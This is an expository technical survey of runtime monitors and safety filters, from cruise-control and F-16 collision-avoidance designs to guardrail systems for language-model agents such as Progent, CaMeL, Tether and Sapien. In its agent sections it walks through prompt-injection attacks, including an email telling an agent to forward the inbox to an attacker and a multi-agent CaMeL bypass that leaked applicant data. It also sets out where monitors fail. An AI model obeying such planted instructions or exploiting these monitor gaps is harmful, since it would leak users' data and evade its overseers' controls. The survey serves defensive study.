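A ban on leaking a secret fails the first condition, because whether an output reveals the secret depends on what the program would have output if the secret had been different. A guarantee that every paying customer eventually receives the goods fails the third, because at any point the delivery might still come. A monitor can enforce the weaker rule that a seller who has taken a payment does nothing else before delivering, but a seller who takes a payment and then does nothing at all also satisfies that rule.

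Monitors can't enforce some safety properties either. One example is a rule that nobody may wait longer than a fixed number of seconds for a shared resource. A violation can be detected in finite time, but stopping the program doesn't prevent it, because time keeps passing. If the limit counts the program's own steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it.

Like the clock, a car travelling at 30 metres per second keeps going when a monitor halts its cruise controller's program. For software, Schneider considers replacing a forbidden step with an acceptable one to be much the same as stopping the program. For a car, the difference matters because the monitor has to brake, and has to start early enough.

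Every monitor must intercept all relevant actions, and the monitored program must not be able to change the monitor's rules or memory. The first requirement is hard to meet. For example, a rule against sending messages after reading a file works only if the designer has found every way the program can send a message.

### Holding actions back

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, studied edit automata, which are monitors that can also suppress a program's actions and insert others. An edit automaton can work like a database transaction. It holds back a series of actions while the program continues as if they had taken effect, then releases them once the series is complete and valid.

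Suppose a program moves money between two accounts and must keep their total the same. The total is wrong between the withdrawal and the deposit, so a monitor that can only stop the program would have to forbid the withdrawal. An edit automaton holds the withdrawal until the program issues the matching deposit, then carries out both.

In general, edit automata can enforce renewal properties, under which an infinite run is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are. These include every safety property and some rules that require something to happen eventually, such as a rule that any program that acts must at some point write an audit record. The monitor must be able to compute whether a finite run is acceptable, and doing nothing must count as acceptable.

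The method fails for actions that the monitor can't hold back. For example, a program that needs a reply to an email can't continue until the email has gone out. Ligatti and colleagues also exclude actions whose effect depends on when they happen, which rules out most of what a vehicle controller does, since a braking command released two seconds late has a different effect. A monitor that overrides a controller can only replace a command at the moment it arrives.

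### From a written rule to a monitor

Linear temporal logic is a notation for rules about sequences of events. Its main operators are G (always), F (at some point from now on) and U (until). The rule that a driverless taxi must not move until its doors are closed becomes

`(not moving) U closed`

A program can translate this formula into a small machine that updates its verdict after every observation:

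| Current verdict | Doors closed | Doors open, taxi still | Doors open, taxi moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | Kept | Undecided | Broken |
| Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |

"Kept" means every possible continuation of the run satisfies the rule, and "broken" means none does. To build the machine, the translator makes one automaton for the rule and another for its negation, and removes the states from which no acceptable continuation exists. Both automata then follow the events. The rule is broken if its own automaton has no state left to move to, and kept if the negation's automaton has none.

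The table also exposes a mistake in the formula. Once the doors have closed, the verdict is "kept" for good, even if they later open on a motorway. The operator probably meant

`G (open → not moving)`

A monitor for this formula can reach "broken" but never "kept", because the doors could always open later. With other formulas, the monitor can never reach either verdict. For example, `G F inspected` requires inspections to recur forever, which no finite record can prove or disprove. However, a rule that requires an inspection every 30 days is easy to monitor.

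A monitor can enforce the door rule just by blocking the command to move off, because the taxi is still stationary. A rule that the gap to a wall must stay above zero is harder to enforce because, as with action masks, a crash can become unavoidable before the rule is broken.

### The last moment at which a car can still stop

A car is 20 metres from a wall and approaches it at 10 metres per second. It can brake at 4 metres per second squared, and its controller sets the acceleration every half second. The policy's proposed acceleration is +2 metres per second squared.

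If the car holds an acceleration a for half a second, it covers 5 + 0.125a metres and reaches a speed of 10 + 0.5a. It can still stop in front of the wall if

`5 + 0.125a + (10 + 0.5a)²/8 ≤ 20`

where the fraction is the distance that full braking takes. For a = 2 the left side is 20.375, so the car would hit the wall at about 1.7 metres per second however hard it braked afterwards. The largest acceleration that satisfies the condition is about 1.75. After half a second at that rate the car is 14.8 metres from the wall and needs all of them to stop, so from then on only full braking is safe.

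Engineers have four main designs for such a monitor. Each needs a model of the plant and a measurement of its state. They decide differently, and in this example they produce different commands:

| Design | What the monitor decides | Command in place of +2 |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex | Whether a trusted controller could still recover after the proposed action | −4 |
| Shielding | Which actions on a fixed list leave a way to stay safe | +1, if that is the policy's next choice |
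| Control barrier function | The smallest change that stops the safety margin shrinking too fast | −1, with a cautious setting |
| Predictive filter | The closest action that begins a complete safe plan | About +1.75 |

### Simplex

Simplex combines an untrusted controller, a simple trusted one, and a switch. The switch tests each action the untrusted controller proposes and lets it through if it passes. Otherwise, the trusted controller takes over. Engineers need to verify only the switch and the trusted controller, so the design appeals to people who can't verify the policy. Aviation engineers call this and related approaches run-time assurance.

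The trusted controller may keep the system safe but perform the task badly. In the example it brakes at 4 metres per second squared, although accelerating at 1.75 would have been safe. Half a second later the car is 15.5 metres from the wall at 8 metres per second, and +2 passes the test again. Half a second after that, +2 fails, so the car keeps switching between braking and accelerating as it approaches the wall. Designers usually prevent this by requiring a larger safety margin for handing control back than for taking it away.

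Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, use reinforcement learning to decide when to switch, balancing safety against disruption. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, describe existing switching designs as overly conservative and, in principle, still able to allow violations. Their method also uses reinforcement learning, and in simulated flight it let the experimental controller run more of the time while still guaranteeing safety. A trained switch needs this sort of guarantee, because without one it is a second unverified policy that controls when the first one runs.

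### Shielding

To build a shield, designers compute in advance which actions are safe in each state. The computation requires a finite number of states, so they divide continuous quantities such as speed into steps.

Suppose a car moves along a row of cells towards a wall. At each step it can lower its speed by 1, keep it or raise it by 1, and it then moves forward by that many cells. The designer's program starts with all states in which the car has not crashed and repeatedly removes those from which every action leads to a crash or to a removed state:

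- At speed 3 with one free cell ahead, even braking to speed 2 causes a crash, so the first round removes this state. It also removes speed 2 with no free cells.
- At speed 3 with two free cells, the car can brake to speed 2 and survive the step. But it then has no free cells left at speed 2, a state the first round removed, so the second round removes this state too.
- At speed 3 with three free cells, the car can brake to 2, then 1, then 0 without hitting the wall, so the state stays.

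When a round removes nothing, the remaining states form an invariant, and the shield permits only actions that keep the system inside it. If other vehicles can move, a state is kept only if some action is safe against every move they could make.

A shield can act before the policy chooses, by masking the forbidden actions, or afterwards, by replacing a forbidden choice. In the wall example, if the possible actions are −4, −2, 0, +1 and +2, the shield removes only +2. The main weakness of this method is that the table of states can become too large. Dividing each of eight variables into 100 steps, for example, gives 10¹⁶ states.

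### Control barrier functions

Barrier certificates, described above, use a function h of the state that is negative everywhere outside the safe set. There, a verifier checks an inequality for a finished controller. A filter uses nearly the same inequality to choose each action while the machine runs:

`minimise ‖u − u_policy‖²`
`subject to ∇h(x) · (F(x) + G(x)u) ≥ −α · h(x)`

Here u is the action, F(x) is the motion the state would have without any action, and G(x)u is the motion the action adds. The filter looks for an action that keeps h from falling too fast and is as close as possible to the policy's proposal. In most designs this is a quadratic program, which computers solve very quickly.

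For the car, let h be the distance that would be left over after an emergency stop, which is the gap minus v²/8. At 20 metres and 10 metres per second, h = 7.5. Its rate of change is −v(1 + a/4), so the constraint becomes

`10 · (1 + a/4) ≤ 7.5α`, which means `a ≤ 3α − 4`

With α = 1 the filter changes +2 to −1, so the car begins to brake gently well before it has to. With α = 2 it lets +2 through. The constraint always has a solution, because full braking leaves h unchanged. That would not be guaranteed if h were the gap. Its rate of change would then be −v, which doesn't depend on the acceleration, so when the constraint failed, no action could immediately satisfy it again.

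The result for α = 2 seems to contradict the earlier calculation, in which half a second at +2 made a crash unavoidable. They differ because the constraint applies only to a single instant. A filter that recalculates a hundred times a second would stop allowing +2 as the car gets closer, but one that runs every half second needs an extra margin to cover the time between runs.

### Predictive filters

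A predictive filter looks for a whole plan instead of a single action. At each step it does the following:

1. It takes the proposed action as the start of a plan.
2. It searches for a continuation that keeps every limit and ends in a state known to be safe, such as standing still.
3. If it finds one, it carries out the action and stores the continuation.
4. If it doesn't, it looks for the closest action that has such a continuation. If that search also fails or runs out of time, it carries out the next step of the plan it stored last.

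The stored plan provides the guarantee because the filter has already checked it. In the wall example, the filter allows about +1.75 and stores a plan to brake fully for the following 2.7 seconds.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a cheaper version, called Guardrails, that needs no search. It simulates one fixed backup manoeuvre from the current state and records the smallest margin to any limit along the way, including a margin at the end that shows whether the manoeuvre has brought the machine to safety. Call this smallest margin m. The filter then mixes the two commands:

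`command = (1 − λ) · proposal + λ · backup`
`λ = e^(−β · max(0, m))`

When the margin is zero, λ is 1 and the backup has full control. In the car example, with β = 0.5 per metre, the policy would keep 98% of the control at a margin of 7.5 metres and 39% at a margin of one metre. At one metre, a proposal of +2 and a backup of −4 would mix to about −1.6. Singletary and colleagues chose this design because standard barrier filters built on a simulated backup need the gradient of the margin, which takes a lot of computation for models with as many variables as an aircraft model.

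### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

Combat aircraft provide the best evidence that monitors work in service. Flying into the ground is the leading cause of death in F-16 accidents, partly because hard turns can leave pilots disoriented or unconscious. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System compares the aircraft's predicted path with the terrain. When it predicts a collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. The US Air Force began fitting it to its F-16s in 2014 and has credited it with saving more than ten pilots.

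This is close to Simplex, with a human pilot as the untrusted controller. It shows that a monitor with one simple manoeuvre can rescue a controller far more capable than itself. But the conditions suit it well, because the terrain doesn't move and pulling up is almost always the right response.

ASTM F3269, an industry standard first published in 2017 and revised in 2021, describes how to build aircraft systems along these lines. It places a complex function, which may be a neural network, inside a structure made up of a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. Engineers apply the strict assurance work to that structure instead of to the complex function. The standard doesn't supply the monitor's limits or a safe manoeuvre for each aircraft, so a manufacturer can follow it and still choose a bad limit.

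### The X-62A flights

The X-62A VISTA is an F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School has modified to test flight-control software. In 2023, learned policies flew it in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, coming within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. Safety pilots on board could switch the AI off, but never had to during the dogfights.

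The aircraft also has an automatic layer of "safety trips" that monitor more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. Engineers first proved this system in the late 1990s and left it unchanged when they installed machine-learning models. Having an unchanged safety system is a clear advantage for a team that rewrites its policy between flights. The team also wrote safety algorithms for the AI pilot. According to a DARPA video cited by Breaking Defense (2024), the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight.

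The record is encouraging but short. Even if all 21 flights had been dogfights, having no interventions would be compatible with a true rate of about one in eight flights. The record also counts only the pilots' interventions. An engineer judging the monitor would want to know how often the automatic trips disengaged the AI, and whether the aircraft would have been in danger without them.

#### Guardrails in flight

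Guardrails flew on the X-62A in 14 tests over five flights in September 2024. A human pilot stood in for the AI and tried to break the limits. The backup manoeuvre was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, which leads away from a forbidden area.

In the altitude test, the pilot tried to climb above a ceiling of 22,700 feet and descend below a floor of 18,700 feet. The aircraft stayed between them, and the pilot always kept some control. In another test, the pilot spent about 25 seconds trying to roll towards a geofence (the edge of a forbidden area) while Guardrails held the aircraft parallel to it. Later tests combined the geofence with an altitude floor and a limit of 4 g on the acceleration felt by the pilot, so one backup manoeuvre had to satisfy all three limits. In one of these tests, Guardrails banked the aircraft to 75 degrees. A level turn at that angle takes 1/cos 75° ≈ 3.9 g,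 so the manoeuvre was only just within the 4 g limit.

Singletary and colleagues state that Guardrails kept the prescribed limits in every test, but their plots show the measured acceleration exceeding its limit by fractions of a g. These violations were harmless. The limit was enforced by clipping the commanded acceleration, which is enough in their model because the modeled aircraft approaches the command smoothly and never overshoots it. The real controls do overshoot, so the theorem, which was proved for the model, does not guarantee that the aircraft stays within this limit.

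The altitude test revealed two other problems. Guardrails began to intervene relatively far from the floor, and the aircraft bounced gently up and down while the pilot pushed against a limit. Giving the backup more control near the boundary would damp the bouncing but leave the pilot with less control.

These flights don't show how the filter handles a learned policy. An earlier simulation study by members of the same team, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), placed a barrier filter over a neural-network controller. It simulated a detailed model of the X-62A heading towards another aircraft. A learned policy may well test the filter harder than a human pilot would, because it can push against a limit for hours in ways no pilot would think of.

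#### Flights in 2026

Learned policies now fly aircraft more often. In April 2026, AI agents used live infrared sensor data to steer the X-62A through 27 interceptions of airborne targets in eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). A parallel programme tested safety rules that keep autonomous aircraft within user-set limits, but Kohler (2026), in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, gives no results. In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was also flying a converted standard F-16, with a human supervising. The interceptions demonstrate what the policies can do, but they are evidence about the monitors only if a policy issued a command that would have broken a limit.

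### Learned driving policies with a rule-based partner

Carmakers have adopted a similar structure. In January 2026 NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described the system for the Mercedes-Benz CLA. A network trained to turn sensor data into a driving path does most of the driving, and a conventional, largely hand-written driving system runs beside it. An evaluator gives control to the conventional system when it rates the network as too unreliable for the situation.

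The arrangement resembles Simplex but differs from it in two ways. First, the fallback has to handle traffic, so it is itself a complicated program that no one could prove much about. Second, the evaluator decides based on confidence, whereas a Simplex switch tests whether the fallback could still recover. A network can be confident and wrong, and even a correct loss of confidence is useless if it comes too late for the car to stop.

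Accident figures for such cars would not show how much the monitor contributes to safety, because a human driver also has to supervise. More informative figures would be how often the conventional system takes over, how often it does so unnecessarily, and how many dangerous plans the evaluator fails to reject.

### Errors in brakes, sensors and timing

All four designs depend on numbers that may be wrong. Suppose the brakes in the wall example achieve only 3.5 metres per second squared, perhaps because the road is damp. The filter still allows an acceleration of +1.75 because it calculates with a braking rate of 4. Half a second later the car is 14.8 metres from the wall, travelling at 10.9 metres per second, and needs 16.9 metres to stop. It hits the wall at about 3.8 metres per second, although the filter worked as designed.

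The designer can calculate with a worse case instead. The largest permitted acceleration then falls:

| Assumption | Largest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|
| Braking at 4, exact distance | 1.75 |
| Braking at 4, distance sensor may read 1 metre too high | 1.07 |
| Braking at 3.5, exact distance | 0.45 |
| Braking at 3.5, distance sensor may read 1 metre too high | −0.2 |

A delay has much the same effect as a sensor error. If the distance measurement is a tenth of a second old, the car has already moved a metre closer to the wall. A monitor that uses the same sensor as the policy is subject to the same sensor errors. If their shared camera fails to detect the wall, neither will brake, so a monitor benefits a lot from having its own sensor, such as a radar.

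### Missing fallbacks and excessive intervention

A monitor also needs a safe action to fall back on. A car facing a wall can stop, but stopping in the fast lane of a motorway may cause a collision. If a lorry is close behind, the safety limits at the front and rear may require opposite actions. An aeroplane can't stop in flight, so Guardrails uses a turn instead.

The monitor must also start working while recovery is still possible. In the VerticalCAS runs that no advisory could have kept within the limit, a monitor could only have reduced the damage.

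The table above also shows how much caution can restrict a controller, since two modest allowances turn a permitted acceleration of 1.75 into a requirement to brake. Schneider points out that a stricter rule never permits a run that the original rule forbids, but that the strictest rule permits nothing. A filter that brakes when it doesn't need to is safe in the model, but on the road it may cause rear-end collisions, and its owner may switch it off.

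Designers can reduce unnecessary interventions with a better backup manoeuvre, since a car that can also swerve can recover from more states than one that can only brake. They can also have the car measure road conditions instead of assuming the worst. If it measures a dry road, it can safely use the figure of 4, provided that the measurement is right.

### Checking the model while the system runs

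ModelPlex, which Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced in 2014, addresses the danger of a wrong model. It takes a model of the controller and the plant that an engineer has proved safe and derives conditions that a computer can check during operation. One type of condition tests whether the proof permits the controller's output. Another tests whether the model allows the change between two successive measurements. The proof applies to the real run as long as the conditions hold, and a fallback takes over when one fails. Teuber and colleagues used ModelPlex to obtain the formula that their networks had to satisfy.

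In the wall example, the model contains brakes that achieve at least 4 metres per second squared, so half a second of full braking must satisfy

`new speed ≤ old speed − 2`

With the weaker brakes, the speed falls by only 1.75 metres per second, from 10.9 to about 9.1. The condition fails, so the monitor correctly detects that the model is wrong. But the car is now 9.8 metres from the wall and needs 11.9 metres to stop. It is already braking as hard as it can, so the fallback cannot make it stop any sooner.

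An earlier, gentler stop would not have revealed the fault, because brakes limited to 3.5 can still deliver 1 or 2. The measurements must also be accurate enough, since a speed sensor error of 0.25 metres per second could hide the discrepancy or raise a false alarm.

ModelPlex can also derive predictive conditions that leave a margin for deviations up to a set limit. The fallback is then safe against such deviations, but the designer has to choose the limit in advance, and the permitted acceleration falls as it does in the table. The check is more useful for errors that build up slowly. In the earlier example of a speed sensor reading slightly low, a monitor that compared successive distance measurements could detect the shrinking gap while the car still had room to brake.

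## Constraints on agents too large to verify

The monitors in the previous section compare quantities such as distance and speed with a model of the physical system being controlled. A language-model agent that reads email and moves money does not control a system with known equations. It is also far too large for the methods that prove limits on small controllers.

One reason is size. Verifiers already struggle with transformers of 76,000 weights, and GPT2-XL has about 20,000 times as many.

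A faster verifier would still need a region of inputs to check. For ACAS Xu, an engineer can specify that region as ranges for five numbers. An agent takes in text, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different messages of 100 tokens. Nobody knows how to mathematically define the set of all emails that ask for a refund. Every tool call also adds new text to the next input.

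Engineers also lack a formal condition that the agent's outputs must satisfy. A call to `send_money` is correct if the user asked for a refund, but theft if they asked for a summary of their inbox. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three requirements: keeping within physical limits, making decisions that suit the context, and respecting people's intentions and norms. Engineers can write physical limits as formulas, but nobody has a formula for suitability or intent. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, calls whole-system proof impractical for pipelines that contain a large language model and treats runtime monitoring as a complement.

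### One tool call

An agent can affect the outside world only through its tools, so a monitor can stand between the agent and the tools. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, give an example. A user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The list says to summarise recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account. One of those emails contains a prompt injection, which is text planted to make the agent follow an attacker's instructions. It tells the agent to forward the inbox to eve@evil.com. Suppose that the agent obeys:

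1. The agent outputs a structured request to call `send_email`, with Eve's address as the recipient and the inbox as the body. Nothing has been sent yet.
2. The monitor, an ordinary program outside the model, intercepts the request and looks up the rules for `send_email`.
3. It compares the arguments with those rules. Some monitors also check where the data came from.
4. It allows the call, blocks it or asks the user. If it blocks the call, it returns an error message so that the agent can continue with the original task.

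Here no rule allows the agent to send email, so the monitor blocks the call. The agent then posts the summary to Slack, which the rules do allow. The result doesn't depend on whether the model recognised the attack, which sets the monitor apart from the many guardrails that are classifiers flagging suspicious text. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) notes that developers of such systems measure safety rather than guarantee it.

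### Rules about tools and arguments

AgentSpec is a small language for such rules. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, give this rule for bank transfers:

`trigger Transfer`
`check !is_to_family_member`
`enforce user_inspection`

The exclamation mark means "not", so the agent must ask the user before it sends money to anyone outside the family. A rule can also stop the agent, substitute another action or prompt the model to reconsider. An action that triggers no rule goes ahead, so whoever writes the rules has to anticipate every danger.

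Progent reverses this default and blocks any call that no rule allows. In the email example, its rules include

`allow send_slack_msg when to = alice`

A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. This is risky, because a prompt injection could deceive the model that writes the rules as well. Progent therefore compares the old policy P with the proposed policy P′. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, it tests whether

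`A(P′) ⊆ A(P)`

An automatic solver searches for a call that the proposed rules P′ allow and the current rules P forbid. If there is none, the change only removes permissions and takes effect at once. For example, if the agent can send Slack messages to anyone, a change that lets it message only Alice passes this test. Adding permission to send email fails it and needs approval.

### Rules about where data came from

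A permitted call can still carry an attacker's data. Google DeepMind designed CaMeL (2025) to control this as well, and Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. A privileged model sees the user's request but no outside content, and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model reads the outside content but cannot call tools. To tell Bob about a meeting, the plan might be:

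`messages = read_channel("general")`
`address = quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", messages)`
`send_message(address, "Meeting at 3pm")`

A planted instruction in the channel can't add a fourth line, because the privileged model wrote the plan before anyone read the channel. It can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. CaMeL therefore tags every value with its sources and permitted readers, and runs a policy function before each call. The function for changing a password amounts to

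`if is_trusted(password): allow, otherwise: deny`

A similar rule for message recipients would stop the plan above, even when the address really is Bob's, because the address came from untrusted text.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows that CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together. The researchers asked three agents, each running CaMeL, to summarise a database of job applicants and send the summary on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction. The coordinating agent included the database summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted. The messaging agent's privileged model therefore read the planted text and wrote a plan that also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. The researchers' remedy, Multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted values between agents through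 separate channels. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which presents a formally verified interpreter for agents, reports further gaps in CaMeL's defences.

CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It translates the plan into a finite-state machine and tests it against temporal rules such as

`G (create_ticket → F (resolve or escalate))`

One rule requires the agent to eventually resolve or escalate every security ticket it opens. A monitor that can only stop a run cannot enforce such a rule, but a checker that has the complete plan can reject a plan that leaves a ticket open. The researchers wrote seven unsafe plans for a security team's agent. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified CaMeL caught one. This difference is expected, because the researchers chose the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express.

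### A proof that leaves out the model

Coding agents are harder to monitor, because one command can start a script that reads, copies and uploads files. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and holds back its network requests. It then infers from the operating system's records what the command did, and keeps the results only if the rules set for the agent allow them.

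Tether gives each file a label, such as Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret. One of its rules, simplified, is

`on upload(file, site): allow if label(file) ≤ Public`

Suppose an agent uploads a public report, overwrites the report with a sensitive inventory, and runs the same upload command again. Overwriting the report changes its label to Sensitive, so Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second. Tether would still block the second upload if the agent copied the inventory through several temporary files first, because each copy gets the Sensitive label.

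The researchers proved seven properties of their 24-rule policy in Lean, a proof assistant like Rocq. One is that secret data never reaches the agent. Tether also keeps a label for everything the agent has seen, and reading a file updates it:

`new label = max(old label, label of the file)`

The policy allows the agent to read a file only if the file's label is at most Sensitive. So if the agent's own label is at most Sensitive before a read, it still is afterward. The same holds for data received over the network, and no other action changes the agent's label. By induction, the agent's label never reaches Secret, however long the agent runs.

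This is the same kind of argument as for the cruise controller's invariant, but it needs no condition on the policy that proposes the actions. The theorem covers every sequence of allowed actions, so the agent can have any number of weights. The theorem assumes that Tether interprets each command correctly, which the researchers did not prove. They tested it with randomly generated scripts and simulated attacks, and fixed the gaps they found.

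### Rules for one task at a time

A fixed rule about `send_money` must either permit theft or prevent refunds. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, have a language model write a new policy for each request. The policy specifies which sequences of calls are allowed and can refer to earlier results. For "refund the person who sent me money last week", it could be written in simplified form as

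`list_transactions@past . send_money(recipient and amount from past)`

The dot means "followed by", and `@past` stores the result of the first call. The agent must read the transactions first, and can then send money only to someone who paid the user, and only in the amount that person paid. A plain list of permitted tools would let it send any sum to anyone.

The model that writes the policy sees only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so text planted in an email can't reach it. The exception is a request that delegates the task to a document, such as "do the tasks on my to-do list". In that case, Sapien writes the rest of the policy after the agent fetches the list. If an attacker can edit the list, the policy will permit the attacker's tasks.

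### Test results

AgentDojo, a common benchmark, combines 97 everyday tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work with planted instructions. Toolathlon has 108 longer tasks, for which Tiffany and colleagues wrote their own attacks. ASB covers ten other types of agent.

| System and test | Attacks or hazards that succeed without it | With it | Effect on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, household robot | 0 to 79%, depending on the hazard | 0% | 54.3% completed instead of 58.6% |
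| Progent, AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% | Completion about the same |
| Progent, ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% | Completion about the same |
| CaMeL in each agent of a team | 12.9% | 0.2% | See below |
| Multi-CaMeL, same test | 12.9% | 0.0% | Fewer completed, with a modest loss for the strongest models |
| Tether, recorded coding runs | All 344 | 0% | 4.7% of harmless runs blocked |
| Sapien, AgentDojo | All 949 | 4.8 to 6.8% | 1 to 5 fewer tasks completed out of 97 |
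| Sapien, Toolathlon | All 212 | 35.4% | Completion within 4% |

The attack figures measure different things. Progent counts attacks that both deceived the agent and got past the monitor. Sapien assumes that the attacker already controls the agent completely, and counts an attack as successful if the policy permits any sequence of calls that achieves the attacker's goal. Sapien's 5 to 7% may therefore reflect stronger protection than Progent's 1%.

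The Toolathlon result is worse because the attacks there use tools that the task needs. A list of permitted tool names stopped 83 to 87% of the attacks on AgentDojo but only 32% of those on Toolathlon. Sapien stopped about 65% of the Toolathlon attacks. Writing Sapien's policy took an average of 148 seconds per Toolathlon task and raised the total time from 548 to 679 seconds.

AgentSpec got a perfect score on household hazards, but Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the hazards being tested. In a separate test on risky code, the rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs the agent tried to run. The paper's figure of over 90% appears to exclude 58 programs that did not contain the requested flaw.

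The best available figure on task completion for CaMeL alone comes from Nikolaou and colleagues. In their tests without attacks, CaMeL completed 49 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks and CaMeLoT completed 51. They used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and ran no unprotected agent for comparison, so these figures don't show how much CaMeL reduces task completion.

Tether's figures cover only runs in which it could follow every action. They exclude runs with background processes or database queries, as well as attacks that break no rule about data flow. The runs were recordings, so an agent could not try another way to finish its task after a block. On the same recordings, Auto Mode in Anthropic's Claude Code, a reviewer based on a language model, caught 91.6% of attacks and blocked 9.7% of harmless runs. When given Tether's policy to read, it blocked only 3.5% of harmless runs but caught fewer attacks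 (89.2%). A written policy evidently protects better when a program enforces it than when a model interprets it.

### From written rules to robot monitors

Robots that plan with language models need rules about places and objects. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023) describes an early system that enforced constraints written in temporal logic on such robots. RoboGuard, described in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025), uses a separate, trusted language model to translate rules from ordinary language into constraints specific to the robot's surroundings.

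Suppose that a rule forbids blocking emergency exits, and the robot's map shows exits at doors 1 and 4. The trusted model could produce

`G (not parked_at_door_1) and G (not parked_at_door_4)`

If an attacker persuades the robot's planner to park at door 4, RoboGuard looks for a plan that satisfies the formula and changes the original as little as possible. According to the survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), this cut unsafe executions from over 90% to under 2.5%.

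The formal part guarantees only that the plan satisfies the formula. If the map omits an exit, or the trusted model misinterprets the rule, the formula will be wrong. The RoboGuard paper calls this model the root of trust, but it is much less predictable than a chip serving that role.

Newer systems extend the approach. *LabGuard* (2026) translates written laboratory rules, such as bans on mixing certain chemicals, into monitors that allow, modify or block each of a laboratory robot's actions. *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (2026) uses signal temporal logic, which can express distances and deadlines as well as the order of events. The robot's model performs its usual task while a separate layer enforces the constraint.

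### Vassilev's theorem

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, argues that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The journal IEEE Security and Privacy published the proof in May 2026. It uses these definitions:

- Π is a policy on which prompts an AI system must refuse.
- Γ is the set of prompts that Π deems unacceptable and blocks. It is infinite, because anyone can lengthen a bad prompt by adding harmless text.
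- C is a checker, a program that receives a statement T and a proposed proof p. It returns 1 exactly when T is true and p is a proof that it can verify.

The theorem states that for every checker C there is a true statement T such that

`C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every p`

The proof adapts Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. For a prompt x in Γ and a number n, let T be the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits".

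1. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Γ is infinite, so T is true for some x.
2. Consider a program that searches through all prompts in Γ and all possible proofs, and outputs the first x for which C accepts a proof of T.
3. This program is short, because n appears in it only once and takes up about log₂ n bits. If the rest of the program has 10,000 bits and n is a million, the total is about 10,020 bits.
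4. If the search succeeded, a program of 10,020 bits would output x just after C had verified that no program of a million bits or fewer can do so. The search therefore never succeeds, and C accepts no proof of T for any x, even where T is true.

Vassilev also gives a version for real models, which accept prompts of limited length.

The argument establishes a limit on what a checker can prove, but its conclusion about guardrails doesn't follow. The unprovable statement is about the length of programs that output a prompt, which a filter doesn't need. Every prompt in the proof also belongs to Γ, so the policy already blocks it. A filter that refuses all prompts is finite and lets no attack through, so a theorem ruling out robust guardrails would have to require them to let useful prompts pass.

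Experience supports the practical conclusion better than the theorem does. Attackers hide harmful requests in poems, role play or pictures made of text characters, and Vassilev cites a public competition in which prompt attacks on agents succeeded almost every time. NIST, where Vassilev works, announced the proof in June 2026 with advice that is sensible whether or not the theorem supports it: developers should keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

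### Whether the limit reaches rules on actions

Vassilev includes approval workflows and policy engines for actions among the checkers. But Progent's rule for Slack only requires the monitor to compare the recipient with "alice", which it can do correctly for every call. A prompt cannot change the result of that comparison. It can make the agent propose a different call, but the monitor checks that call in the same way. The theorem does not provide a way around such a rule.

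Checking a proposed action has a limit when the action is itself a program. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers a gatekeeper that must decide from a program's code whether the program will ever perform a forbidden operation. For example, a program might search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and delete all files if it finds one. This program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved or disproved.

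An attacker can replace this search with any other computation. A gatekeeper that could certify every safe program of this kind could therefore recognize every computation that never ends, which Alan Turing's work on the halting problem rules out. Unsafe programs are easier to identify, since running one long enough exposes the violation. For a rule that output must not depend on a secret, the gatekeeper may be unable to confirm either compliance or violation.

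A time limit makes all these questions decidable, but for some programs the checker needs almost as long as the limit. The gatekeeper can instead accept only programs from a class that it can check, but it then rejects some safe programs too. Pérez-Acle found in simulations with 2.2 million random programs that difficult cases are rare unless someone constructs them on purpose.

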